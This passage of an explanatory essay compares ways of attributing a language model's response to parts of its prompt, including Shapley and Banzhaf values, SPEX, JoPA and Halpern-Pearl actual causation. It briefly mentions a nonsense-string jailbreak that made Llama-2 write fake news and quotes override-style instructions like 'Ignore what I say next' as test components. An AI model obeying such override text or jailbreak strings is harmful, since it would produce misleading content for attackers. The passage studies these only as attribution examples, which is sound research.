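This gives every background the same weight. A linear fit produces this average because each of the other segments is present in half the combinations that include segment i and in half of those that don't. Comparing the two groups therefore isolates the effect of segment i, and the fitted weight is the difference between their averages. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves the equivalence for any function of this kind and notes that a version for yes-or-no voting games dates from 1992. ContextCite fits log-odds using few runs and a penalty, so its scores approximate the Banzhaf values of the log-odds.

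Shapley values come from a different linear fit, which *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes as a regression that weights combinations unequally and requires the formula to be exact for the empty set and the full set.

The Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same with two notes, but they differ more as the number of copies grows. Suppose a prompt states the meeting time in four notes, any one of which is enough. A copy has an effect only when the other three are absent. In a random order, it comes before the other three a quarter of the time, so its Shapley value is 0.90 / 4 = 0.225. When coin flips decide which notes are present, the other three are all absent one time in eight, so its Banzhaf value is 0.90 / 8 = 0.1125. The four Shapley values add up to 0.90, while the four Banzhaf values add up to 0.45. With ten copies, each has a Shapley value of 0.09 and a Banzhaf value of less than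 0.002.

*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) describes the Shapley and Banzhaf values as expected effects under different probabilities for the background. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each possible number of other segments. The Banzhaf value includes each other segment by a coin flip, so for a sentence among 98, about 95% of the backgrounds contain between 39 and 58 of the others. The background the user supplied, with all 97 others present, has a weight of 1/98 in the Shapley value and almost none in the Banzhaf value. Someone who asks why the model gave this response to this prompt may reasonably doubt that the question is answered by an average dominated by documents with many sentences missing.

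### Finding interactions in long prompts

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from single segments to interactions between segments. It starts with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores for sentiment, though the praise comes from the two words together.

SPEX rewrites v as a sum of terms, one for each set of segments, using a form of the Fourier transform. For the meeting examples the terms are:

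| Term | Repeated-fact case | Two-part case |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.725 | 0.275 |
| A | −0.225 | −0.225 |
| B | −0.225 | −0.225 |
| A and B | −0.225 | +0.225 |

The probability for any combination is the sum of the four terms, with a term's sign reversed if an odd number of its notes is present. In the repeated-fact case with only note A present, the sum is 0.725 + 0.225 − 0.225 + 0.225 = 0.95. The A and B terms are each minus half of that note's Banzhaf value, and the joint term is a quarter of the interaction.

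A prompt with 1,000 segments has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such terms. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few are large and that each of these involves few segments. They choose deletions that combine the terms into a small number of groups, and the results give only each group's total. If few terms are large, many groups contain just one large term.

To identify the term, the algorithm repeats the runs with certain segments switched, deleting those it had kept and keeping those it had deleted. A term changes sign when an odd number of its segments are switched, so the pattern of sign changes over several repeats identifies the term. The switches follow an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals, so the method can tolerate some measurement errors. The algorithm then uses the terms it has found to separate those in groups that contain several.

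Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews, HotpotQA and DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. For each example, they made 10,000 random deletions and measured how much of the variation in the model's output each method could predict. On long inputs, SPEX beat methods without interactions by up to 20%. In one HotpotQA prompt of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that these annotations are a flat list, so it is unclear how well they match an explanation made of interactions. It also notes that researchers have tried SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

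The method can also suggest why a model went wrong. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false. The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", a combination typical of the original puzzle. They suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version.

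Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that this takes about 20,000 runs for a prompt with 100 segments. They cut the number to about a tenth by using the observation that large interactions tend to come with smaller ones inside them. If three sentences interact strongly, pairs of those sentences usually do too. They listed the largest terms for a sample of movie reviews and captioned images, then removed one segment from each term. The smaller set was also on the list more than 80% of the time.

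ProxySPEX deletes random segments, records the model's outputs, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict them. These are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and they learn nested interactions well. ProxySPEX can then compute the terms from the trees without running the language model again, and about 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. On four datasets, including HotpotQA, it predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear fit like ContextCite's. The linear fit stopped improving with more runs, which suggests that its errors came from missing interactions and not just from too little data. Shapley values, used as a linear formula to predict the same outputs, did worse than always guessing the average output.

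Some interactions contain no smaller ones. Suppose a prompt contains two instructions that each reverse a yes-or-no answer. Either one alone turns "yes" into "no", but both together leave the answer at "yes". Neither instruction has any effect on average, so the trees have no smaller term to help them find the pair. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the trees do poorly on such functions. They add that interactions are harder for people to read than a list of single scores.

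### Applying averages to whole prompts

These methods mostly score supplied documents, but researchers can also average over instructions and examples. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, delete words anywhere in a prompt, generate a new response each time, and compare its wording with the original response. A word's score is the average similarity to the original response when the word is present minus the average when it is absent. The method doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it works on closed models. Despite the name, the calculation is closer to a Banzhaf value than to a Shapley value.

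Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the method scored them lower than the real words. The gap was 0.033 for the method, 0.019 when a language model rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so their gap of 0.017 suggests the test is noisy, and the method's larger gap is modest evidence that it works.

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, asked Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B to complete "3+2=". Before the sum, they placed at most one of seven instructions and any subset of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. They ran all 8,192 combinations and divided the probability of "5" under each by its probability when the sum appeared alone.

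A linear formula with one weight per prompt component explained 72% of the variation in Mistral's scores and 77% in GPT-OSS's. Wrong examples lowered both models' scores. "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered GPT-OSS's score by 3.06, slightly more than "Ignore what I say next" did. The weights correlated at 0.97 and 0.997 with Shapley values adapted to the design, so the choice between these averages made little difference here.

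A linear formula can explain a high percentage of the variation and still miss interactions. In the meeting examples, it explains two thirds of the variation in each case but gives both cases the same weights. The constants fitted for the two models are a further sign of interactions. The constant predicts the score when the sum appears alone, which is 1 by definition, but it was 1.60 for Mistral and 3.32 for GPT-OSS. An average over thousands of prompts with extra material therefore poorly predicted the score for the prompt with none. Adding interactions among up to four examples raised the explained variation to about 85% and 80%. A separate selection procedure picked out pairs of wrong examples, and many of these pairs had positive interactions, which means that a second wrong example often did less damage than its average effect would suggest.

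### Whether "how much" always has an answer

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that some questions about how much each cause contributed have no answer. If two people each lay bricks for a wall, we can compare their contributions by counting bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall is due to each. The philosopher Elliott Sober developed the point in 1988, arguing that two causes can both make a difference even when there is no fact about how much each contributed.

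Lewontin wrote about genes and environments, but the case of two notes in a prompt has the same structure. The Shapley value gives notes A and B 0.45 each because it scores segments with equal effects equally, and no observation of the model shows that half the answer came from note A.

A defender can reply that an average effect need not be a share of the total. The Banzhaf value of 0.45 means that adding note A to a randomly chosen background raises the probability of "3 pm" by 0.45 on average. That is a fact about the model regardless of what Lewontin and Sober show about shares. Dividing the total into shares also makes sense where effects add, as they nearly did in the Antarctica example, and researchers can test whether effects add by measuring interactions.

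But the result of that test depends on the scale. Suppose the probability of a response is 0.50 without either of two sentences, 0.95 with either one alone, and 0.997 with both. On the log-odds scale, each sentence adds 2.94 and there is no interaction. On the probability scale, each adds 0.45 alone but together they add only 0.497, so the interaction is about −0.40. The same four runs are therefore consistent with two independent contributions or with substantial redundancy. The reply justifies average effects as descriptions of the model, but it justifies shares only where effects add on a scale that there is reason to prefer. In other cases, a company that divides money by Shapley value is applying a rule of fairness.

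### The critique of Shapley explanations

Kumar and colleagues argue that the properties that make Shapley's rule suitable for dividing winnings don't make it a good explanation of a model. One of their objections concerns the choice of players, because adding a redundant input can change the scores of all the others even when the model behaves identically. In a prompt, for example, suppose note A gives the meeting time and a second document gives it twice, in two sentences. If a researcher treats the document as one segment, it and note A each get 0.45. If she splits it into its two sentences, each sentence and note A get 0.30, though the prompt and the response are unchanged. The document's total rises from 0.45 to 0.60, so paying writers by Shapley value could reward them for repeating information.

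A researcher can state how she divided the prompt, and some purposes have a natural unit, such as one document per author. This makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't remove the incentive to repeat material.

Kumar and colleagues also question the property that the scores for a sum of games are the sum of the scores for each game. They quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other properties, because adding two games together rarely means anything. But the property is sensible for language models when the scores explain log-probability. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a segment's score for the whole response equals the total of its scores for each sentence of the response. This defence doesn't extend to probabilities or log-odds, which don't add up over tokens.

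Their remaining worry is about what people want from an explanation. They take an example from Miller's survey in which a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that the temperature is the better explanation because it was necessary and neither mutation was. A Shapley calculation agrees with his ranking, giving the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. But the values would be the same for a beetle that grows long wings if the temperature is right or if it has both mutations, and in that case the temperature would not be necessary.

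Even the ranking of inputs by Shapley value can be wrong. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions with yes-or-no inputs, an irrelevant input can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. Here, an input is relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the output and has no unnecessary conditions. A defender of averages could reject that definition, but would then need to give users another explanation of what the ranking is for.

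### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular attribution methods can be no better than random guessing for certain purposes. The main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline.

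People may use an input's score to infer what the model would do if that input changed by a limited amount. For instance, a loan applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, or a doctor whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues consider any test that uses only the score to choose between two hypotheses about this behaviour. In the worst case over the possible models, the test's rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses add up to at most 1, so it does no better than a coin flip.

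The proof relies on the distance between the input and the baseline. For any behaviour near the input, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that behaves that way locally, and they adjust its behaviour elsewhere to produce any score they choose. The local behaviour therefore can't be inferred from the score. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to allow this adjustment, as neural networks are, and inputs that vary continuously or at least take more than a few values.

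In experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods, such as gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images.

The theorem doesn't directly cover segments that are either present or absent, because such a segment has no range of values near "present". It also doesn't cover ContextCite's weights or Banzhaf values, which aren't complete. For example, the Banzhaf values of the four copies of the meeting time added up to half the total. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that prompt attribution is impossible.

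Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of cancer trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect. A similar inference fails for prompts, for the simpler reason that a part's effects can cancel out in the average. In the prompt with two reversing instructions, each instruction lowers the probability of "yes" by 0.90 when it is added first and raises it by 0.90 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is exactly 0. Yet deleting either instruction from the full prompt changes the answer. Each instruction's Banzhaf value is also 0, so switching to that average doesn't help.

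Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which question the user wants answered and then running the model enough times to answer it. They calculate that reliably checking a model with ten continuous inputs for sensitivity to small changes could take about 20,000 runs. Checking the effect of deleting one sentence from a prompt takes one run beyond the original.

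## The view that causes are sets of parts that are necessary or sufficient

Parts of a prompt often work together or substitute for one another, and a list with one score per part doesn't show which. In the meeting examples, notes A and B get the same Shapley values whether the model needed only one note or both. A third account therefore treats the cause of a response as a combination of segments. A user who learns that either note was enough can delete one of them without changing the response.

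### Sufficient sets and necessary sets

This account needs an event that either happens or doesn't. In the meeting examples, the event is that the model outputs "3 pm", and it counts as happening if its probability is at least 0.5. The user's question always stays in the prompt.

- A set of notes is **sufficient** if keeping only those notes preserves the response. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient.
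- A set of notes is **necessary** if removing all of them destroys the response. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it is necessary.

| | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal necessary sets |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated-fact case | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |
| Two-part case | {A, B} | {A} and {B} |

The parking note appears in none of these sets. A necessary set with one member is a but-for cause, so leave-one-out scoring can identify {A} and {B} in the two-part case but not the pair in the repeated-fact case.

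Sufficient sets are useful for reproducing a failure, and necessary sets for preventing it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) looks for the obstacles in a test scene that are enough to make a system crash when the others are removed. Engineers can then keep those obstacles and vary everything else to generate more scenes with the same failure. Someone debugging a long prompt could do the same with the few sentences that reproduce a wrong answer. To stop the wrong answer, she would need to find a necessary set and delete it. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) tests the worked examples in a prompt for both properties, adding examples to see whether they are sufficient for correct answers and removing them to see whether they are necessary.

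If adding a segment never destroys the response, the sufficient sets determine the necessary sets, and vice versa. A necessary set must contain at least one segment from every sufficient set, because otherwise removing it would leave a sufficient set intact. Suppose note A is enough by itself, and notes B and D are enough together. The minimal sufficient sets are then {A} and {B, D}, and the minimal necessary sets are {A, B} and {A, D}.

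The prompt with two instructions that each reverse a yes-or-no answer breaks that condition. Each instruction is necessary for the answer "yes", yet the empty set is sufficient. A stricter definition avoids this by counting a set as sufficient only if the response stays the same whichever other segments are present. The minimal sufficient set is then the pair of instructions. Checking sufficiency this way takes many more runs, because it requires testing every combination of the other segments.

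### The Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause

In 2001, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern proposed a general definition of an actual cause. An actual cause is a cause of one particular event, such as a certain forest fire, whereas "smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about a type of event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of the definition.

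All three describe a situation with variables and equations. For the meeting examples, let A be 1 if note A is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, define B the same way for note B, and let R be 1 if the model outputs "3 pm". The equation is R = max(A, B) in the repeated-fact case and R = min(A, B) in the two-part case. Halpern uses the same two equations for a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and a dropped match.

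Let X be a set of variables with actual values x, and let φ be the event. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

1. **It happened.** Both X = x and φ are true.
2. **It makes a difference under some contingency.** There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with values w, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, if someone changed X to x′ and held W at w, φ would not happen.
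3. **It is minimal.** No smaller set inside X meets the first two conditions. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

The versions differ in which values w they allow. The 2001 version lets W take values it did not actually have, but requires φ to happen when X has its actual values and W is held at w, even if any of the remaining variables are set back to their actual values. The 2005 version adds that φ must still happen when only some of the variables in W are set to their values in w. Halpern's 2015 version allows only the actual values of W, which makes these requirements unnecessary.

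In the repeated-fact case, the 2001 and 2005 versions allow a contingency in which note B is absent. The answer then depends on note A, so A is a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so is B. The 2015 version keeps note B in place when only A is removed, so the answer does not change. The cause is therefore the pair {A, B}, and each note is only part of it. In the two-part case, all three versions make each note a cause, so only the 2015 version distinguishes the two cases by their causes.

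Halpern sees merit in each result in the forest-fire example and doesn't claim to have proved any version right. But the older versions count some seemingly irrelevant things as causes. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, although the assassin has decided not to poison it. Under the older versions, the antidote is a cause of the man's survival because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Similarly, a prompt might contain the instruction "Ignore any commands in the documents" when the documents contain no commands. The older versions could count that instruction as a cause of an ordinary summary, while the 2015 version counts it only as part of a cause, together with the absence of commands.

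### When one cause gets there first

If the only variables are the segments and the response, holding a segment at its actual value means leaving it in the prompt, so the causes under the 2015 version are exactly the minimal necessary sets. The causes can differ from those sets when there are other variables between the segments and the response.

In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it otherwise, so the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw. Halpern adds variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock didn't hit it, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't shatter. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause. Billy's throw is not, because the shattering doesn't depend on it no matter which facts we hold fixed.

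The same reasoning could apply to text that a model writes before its answer. Suppose the model quotes note A and then says "3 pm", but would have quoted note B if note A had been missing. A researcher could delete note A, prevent the model from quoting note B, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, note A is a cause on its own, even though note B gives the same time. But the model might still read the time from note B without quoting it, and then the experiment would not identify note A as a cause on its own.

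The answer can also depend on which variables a researcher chooses. Halpern shows that adding a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning" to the forest-fire example makes the lightning a cause and the match not even part of one, though the fire is the same. He considers this an advantage because the choice of variables expresses which differences someone cares about. That defence is reasonable if the variables stand for real steps in a mechanism. For a prompt, however, a researcher could add a variable for "the answer came from note B alone" and conclude that only note A caused the answer, without learning anything about the model.

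### Degree of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number to the 2001 version. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0.

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six voters has a responsibility of 1, because one changed vote would reverse the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote matters, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the repeated-fact case, someone has to remove note B before note A matters, so k is 1 and each note gets 1/2. In the two-part case, k is 0 and each note gets 1.

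These numbers aren't shares of the credit, because they don't have to add up to 1. The eleven voters' responsibilities add up to 11/6, and the two notes' add up to 2 in the two-part case. A user can still see from them how much backup a segment has, and they differ between the two meeting examples.

They also have some support as a model of human judgement. Miller reports experiments in which Gerstenberg and Lagnado used a triangle-counting game to study how people assign responsibility to members of a group. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual test or a measure based on how far each player's count was from the right number.

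In *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, Bertossi (2026) connects responsibility to the diagnosis of faulty machines. A minimal diagnosis is a set of broken parts that would account for a fault, but would not if any part were left out. A part's responsibility depends on the size of the smallest minimal diagnosis that includes it. Similarly, if removing more segments of a prompt never restores the response, a segment's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal necessary set containing it. Bertossi notes that responsibility can be computed from a classifier's inputs and outputs, without access to its internals.

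Like any single score, responsibility doesn't show how the parts combine. Suppose a prompt contains four notes, A, B, C and D, and the model gives a certain answer if the prompt includes both A and B, or both C and D. Each note has a responsibility of 1/2, but each would also have 1/2 if the model needed at least one of A and B and at least one of C and D. A prompt with only A and B produces the answer in the first case but not in the second, so a user who wants to shorten the prompt still needs to know the sets.

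### JoPA's search for a joint cause

*JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) looks for a small set of tokens that together have a large effect on a response. Its motivating example is the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Removing either "doctor" or "patient" alone has little effect because the model can infer one from the other. A method that deletes one word at a time may therefore rank "his" above both.

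The user chooses a number k, and JoPA tries to find the k tokens that maximise

p(R | full prompt) − p(R | prompt with those k tokens masked)

where R is the original response. The search works as follows:

1. Compute a gradient for each token, which estimates how sharply the response's probability would change if that token began to fade.
2. Mask the k tokens with the largest gradients, ignoring their signs.
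3. Pick one masked token and one unmasked token at random, with probabilities based on the gradients, and swap them.
4. Keep the swap if it makes the original response less likely, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds.

With enough rounds, the search reaches a set that no single swap can improve, though a better set may exist two or more swaps away. In one test, the log-probability of the original response was still falling after 50 rounds, from −67.3 at round 40 to −69.4 at round 50. Starting from random tokens instead of those with the largest gradients gave −66.4 after 50 rounds, which suggests that the gradients help but that much of the drop comes from the swaps.

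Chang and colleagues tested JoPA on Llama-2 and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion parameters. They used about 110 prompts from each of three datasets: Alpaca, a collection of general instructions; tldr_news, which contains technology news to summarise in a headline; and MHC, which contains questions from mental health counselling. After masking three tokens, they measured how much of the original response's average probability per token remained. Captum, one of the methods they compared, scores tokens one at a time. The results for Llama-2 were:

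| Method that chose the three tokens | Alpaca | tldr_news | MHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.842 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.726 | 0.817 | 0.836 |
| Captum | 0.602 | 0.910 | 0.760 |
| JoPA | 0.549 | 0.604 | 0.701 |

Lower numbers mean that the masked tokens mattered more. JoPA also did best on Vicuna, though with a smaller lead over Captum. This measure favours JoPA, which searches for tokens that lower the same probability. Chang and colleagues also had the models respond to the masked prompts and compared the new responses with the original ones. JoPA's choices again changed the responses most, but by a smaller margin. On tldr_news, the similarity in meaning between Llama-2's old and new responses was 0.841 for JoPA, 0.866 for Integrated Gradients and 0.923 for randomly chosen tokens.

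JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt on Llama-2, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for Captum. Much of that gap is probably because Captum processed the response one token at a time. Deleting parts of the prompt one at a time would be much faster if each deletion were tested by scoring a saved response in a single pass.

JoPA has also found causes that a person would be unlikely to guess. In one case, an attacker added a string of apparent nonsense to a request for fake news, and Llama-2 complied. JoPA picked out the fragments "Sud" and "he" from the string, and deleting them made the attack fail.

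However, JoPA always returns exactly k tokens, so its output may not be a minimal necessary set. If we treat each note as one unit and set k to 2, JoPA could return {A, B} in both meeting examples. In the two-part case it could also return {A, C}, because removing A is enough and C, the parking note, just fills the second place. Also running JoPA with k = 1 would distinguish the two examples, as leave-one-out scores do.

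### Finding every actual cause of a prediction

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds all the minimal causes of a small network's prediction under the 2015 definition. The networks take yes-or-no inputs that can affect one another. In one example, a network predicts whether a loan applicant will default, and high expenses can cause negative cash flow, which can lead to unsecured debt. A researcher who changes the applicant's expenses must therefore work out which other inputs would change.

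The network gives this applicant a risk of 0.66, above the bank's limit of 0.5. One cause is the applicant's high expenses. Another is the negative cash flow, but only if the researcher holds the applicant's lack of unsecured debt fixed. Otherwise, removing the negative cash flow would not bring the risk below the limit.

The algorithm tests possible causes in order of size and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found. When a candidate set is changed, each of the other inputs can either keep its actual value or respond to the change. The algorithm leaves these choices open at first and computes upper and lower bounds on the network's output across all of them. If the bounds show that the prediction can't change, the algorithm rejects the candidate. If they show that the prediction must change, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise the algorithm takes one open choice, tries both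 options, and computes new bounds for each.

Strobel and colleagues prove that this method finds every minimal cause. With a limit of three minutes per case, it finished every test with up to 28 inputs. At 28 inputs, there are about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations of a candidate cause and a set of inputs to hold fixed. Checking combinations one by one worked only up to 20 inputs.

They also tested a network that flags households in the U.S. food assistance programme for checks on benefit errors. Ignoring the links between inputs raised the median number of causes per decision from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found that way were spurious. Documents in a prompt usually have no such links, because a user can delete one without changing the rest, but in a conversation the model's earlier replies depend on the user's earlier messages. Similarly, in an agent's record of its work, a search result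 depends on the search the model ran.

### The cost of the search

The number of possible sets doubles with each extra segment, and Strobel and colleagues' method slows down sharply at around 30 inputs, even for networks much smaller than a language model. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete under the 2015 version, so computer scientists believe no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Bertossi writes that computing responsibility is intractable even for yes-or-no inputs.

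Finding one set can take much less computation than finding them all. A researcher can go through the segments in order, delete each one, and put it back only if the response disappears. If adding segments never destroys the response, the segments that remain are a minimal sufficient set. A document of 98 sentences takes 98 deletions. A similar pass that starts with an empty prompt and restores segments finds a minimal necessary set. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) instead gives candidate causes a numerical score and proves that the candidates with the best total score are actual causes. A researcher can then treat the search as an optimisation problem, though finding the best score may be difficult.

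The quick deletion pass has a drawback when notes A and B state the same fact. It deletes whichever note it tries first and keeps the other, so the order of deletion decides which note the user sees.

### Many sets for one response

Strobel and colleagues found more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of the tests their algorithm completed. They argue that an auditor needs all of them, because reporting only one can hide an independent reason for the same decision. This is persuasive when there are two or three causes, but a median of 23 for one household is already a lot to read, and the number can be much larger. Suppose a model recommends a product if the prompt contains at least six favourable reviews, and the prompt contains eleven. Any six reviews form both a minimal sufficient set and a minimal necessary set, so there are 462 of each.

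In that example, the sentence "any six of the eleven were enough" describes all 462 sets, and a responsibility of 1/6 for each review conveys much of the same information. Real prompts will seldom be so regular, but a user can still ask for less than the full list, such as the smallest necessary set or the segments that belong to every sufficient set. In the repeated-fact case, no segment belongs to every sufficient set, so she can correctly conclude that she could delete any one note.

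### Turning a probability into an event

The definitions of necessary and sufficient sets require a yes-or-no outcome, but *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) describes a prompt as affecting the probabilities of output texts. A threshold on those probabilities can provide a yes-or-no outcome, but the choice of threshold can change which parts of the prompt count as causes.

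Suppose the probability of a response is 0.10 when the prompt contains neither sentence D nor sentence E, 0.60 with only D, 0.45 with only E, and 0.90 with both.

| Probability that counts as giving the response | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal necessary sets |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.7 | {D, E} | {D} and {E} |
| At least 0.5 | {D} | {D} |
| At least 0.4 | {D} and {E} | {D, E} |

The same four measurements show that the model needed both sentences if the threshold is high, and that either was enough if it is low. In a similar example from Halpern, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. Each company is a cause if the lethal amount is 120 kilograms. Under the 2015 version, only the larger polluter is a cause if the amount is 80, and the two companies together are the cause if it is 50. Biologists can find out the lethal amount for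 fish, but nothing about the model gives a researcher a reason to use a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.7.

Strobel and colleagues accept that the threshold is a modelling choice. In their synthetic tests, they count a prediction as changed if the output moves by more than 0.3. JoPA avoids a threshold by fixing the number of tokens, but the user then has to choose that number. If the software always takes the most probable token, the model either produces the response or doesn't, and no threshold is necessary. But a tiny change in probability can then reverse the result, and many applications sample their responses instead.

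The threshold matters more for some prompts than for others, and a researcher can measure how much. In the meeting examples, the probability is always 0.05 or 0.95, so every threshold between those values gives the same sets. For sentences D and E, {D} is the only minimal necessary set for thresholds above 0.45 and up to 0.60. Reporting that range with the set would show users how much the result depends on the threshold.

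## The view that contribution must be traced inside the model

In the repeated-fact case, the model may have copied "3 pm" from only note A, copied it from only note B, or combined the two. Deleting notes can't show which happened, because a model that takes the time from the first available note would give the same results as one that takes it from the last. Real documents often repeat facts, and *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports that answers usually stay the same when researchers mask one copy, so masking can't identify the copy the model used.

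On the fourth account, a segment contributed to a response if it took part in the process that produced the response. The question about notes A and B then has an answer even though no deletion reveals it, but we have to examine the network's internal computation to find it.

### Dependence and production

Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) argues that people use the word "cause" for two relations. One is dependence, where one event would not have happened without another. The other is production, where one event helps to bring about another. If Suzy's rock shatters a bottle a moment before Billy's would have, her throw produces the shattering, but the shattering doesn't depend on it. Philosophers call this preemption, where one sufficient cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. If both rocks hit at once and either would have been enough, they call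 it overdetermination. The repeated-fact case could be preemption or overdetermination.

One way to defend dependence is to describe the effect in more detail. Suzy's rock arrived slightly earlier than Billy's would have, so without her throw the bottle would have shattered at a different time. Hall answers with a version in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock", which has sensors and its own engine and would have shattered the bottle at exactly the same time and in the same way if Suzy hadn't thrown. Suzy's throw now makes no difference to any detail of the shattering, but it still broke the bottle. Similarly, a log-probability describes a response in more detail than its wording does, but with a perfect backup, even the log-probability would stay the same when part of the prompt is removed.

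An effect can also depend on something that didn't produce it. In another of Hall's examples, Suzy is flying a bomber and Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would have attacked her. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, although the fight takes place hundreds of miles away and nothing passes from it to Suzy's plane. The same can happen with a prompt that contains an outdated note giving the time as 4 pm and an instruction to ignore that note. The answer "3 pm" may depend on the instruction, even though the instruction doesn't supply the time.

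Hall accepts both production and dependence as causal. *Antipluralism PSA Draft* (2021) defends the stronger view that causation is production alone and that dependence isn't a causal concept. That view is hard to apply to prompts, because someone debugging the prompt would want to find the instruction to ignore the old note. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that no single theory gives a complete account of causation, though several pick out useful concepts.

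### Knowing which inputs mattered and knowing how

Some researchers want to look inside the network even when deletions give a clear result. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, distinguishes what a model used from how it processed it, and recommends studying internal circuits for a complete explanation.

The two-part case shows why this could matter. One model might add the hour in note A to the 2 pm in note B. Another might have learned that meetings after a 2 pm lunch usually start at 3 pm, and use note A only as a sign that the meeting follows lunch. Both models need both notes, so every deletion has the same result in both models. But if note A said "two hours", the first model would answer "4 pm" and the second would still answer "3 pm".

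This edit is itself an input experiment, as a defender of such experiments can point out, but someone has to think of trying it, and examining the computation can suggest which edits to try. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traced how Pythia 70M, a very small language model, continues a numbered list. The first layer had features (patterns of activation with a recognisable meaning) for particular numbers. The second had features for sequences of numbers in any order, and the third had features for increasing sequences. These fed a feature that promotes the next number. Someone who knew this could predict that shuffling the numbers would interfere with the features for increasing sequences but not with those for sequences in any order.

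### Attention weights and what they carry

The simplest way to trace a response is to look at attention. A language model has many layers, each with several attention heads, and each head computes its own weighted average of information from different tokens. If a head gives most of its weight to note A just before the model writes "3", that suggests, but does not prove, that the time came from note A.

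Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this idea on recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. On a set of movie reviews, attention weights had a rank correlation of only about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. They then searched for very different weights that would give the same output. For one negative review, the network's own weights emphasised "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was", but the network was equally confident with either set that the review was negative. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible.

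Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They also found that the substitute weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, so their existence didn't show that attention was useless as an explanation.

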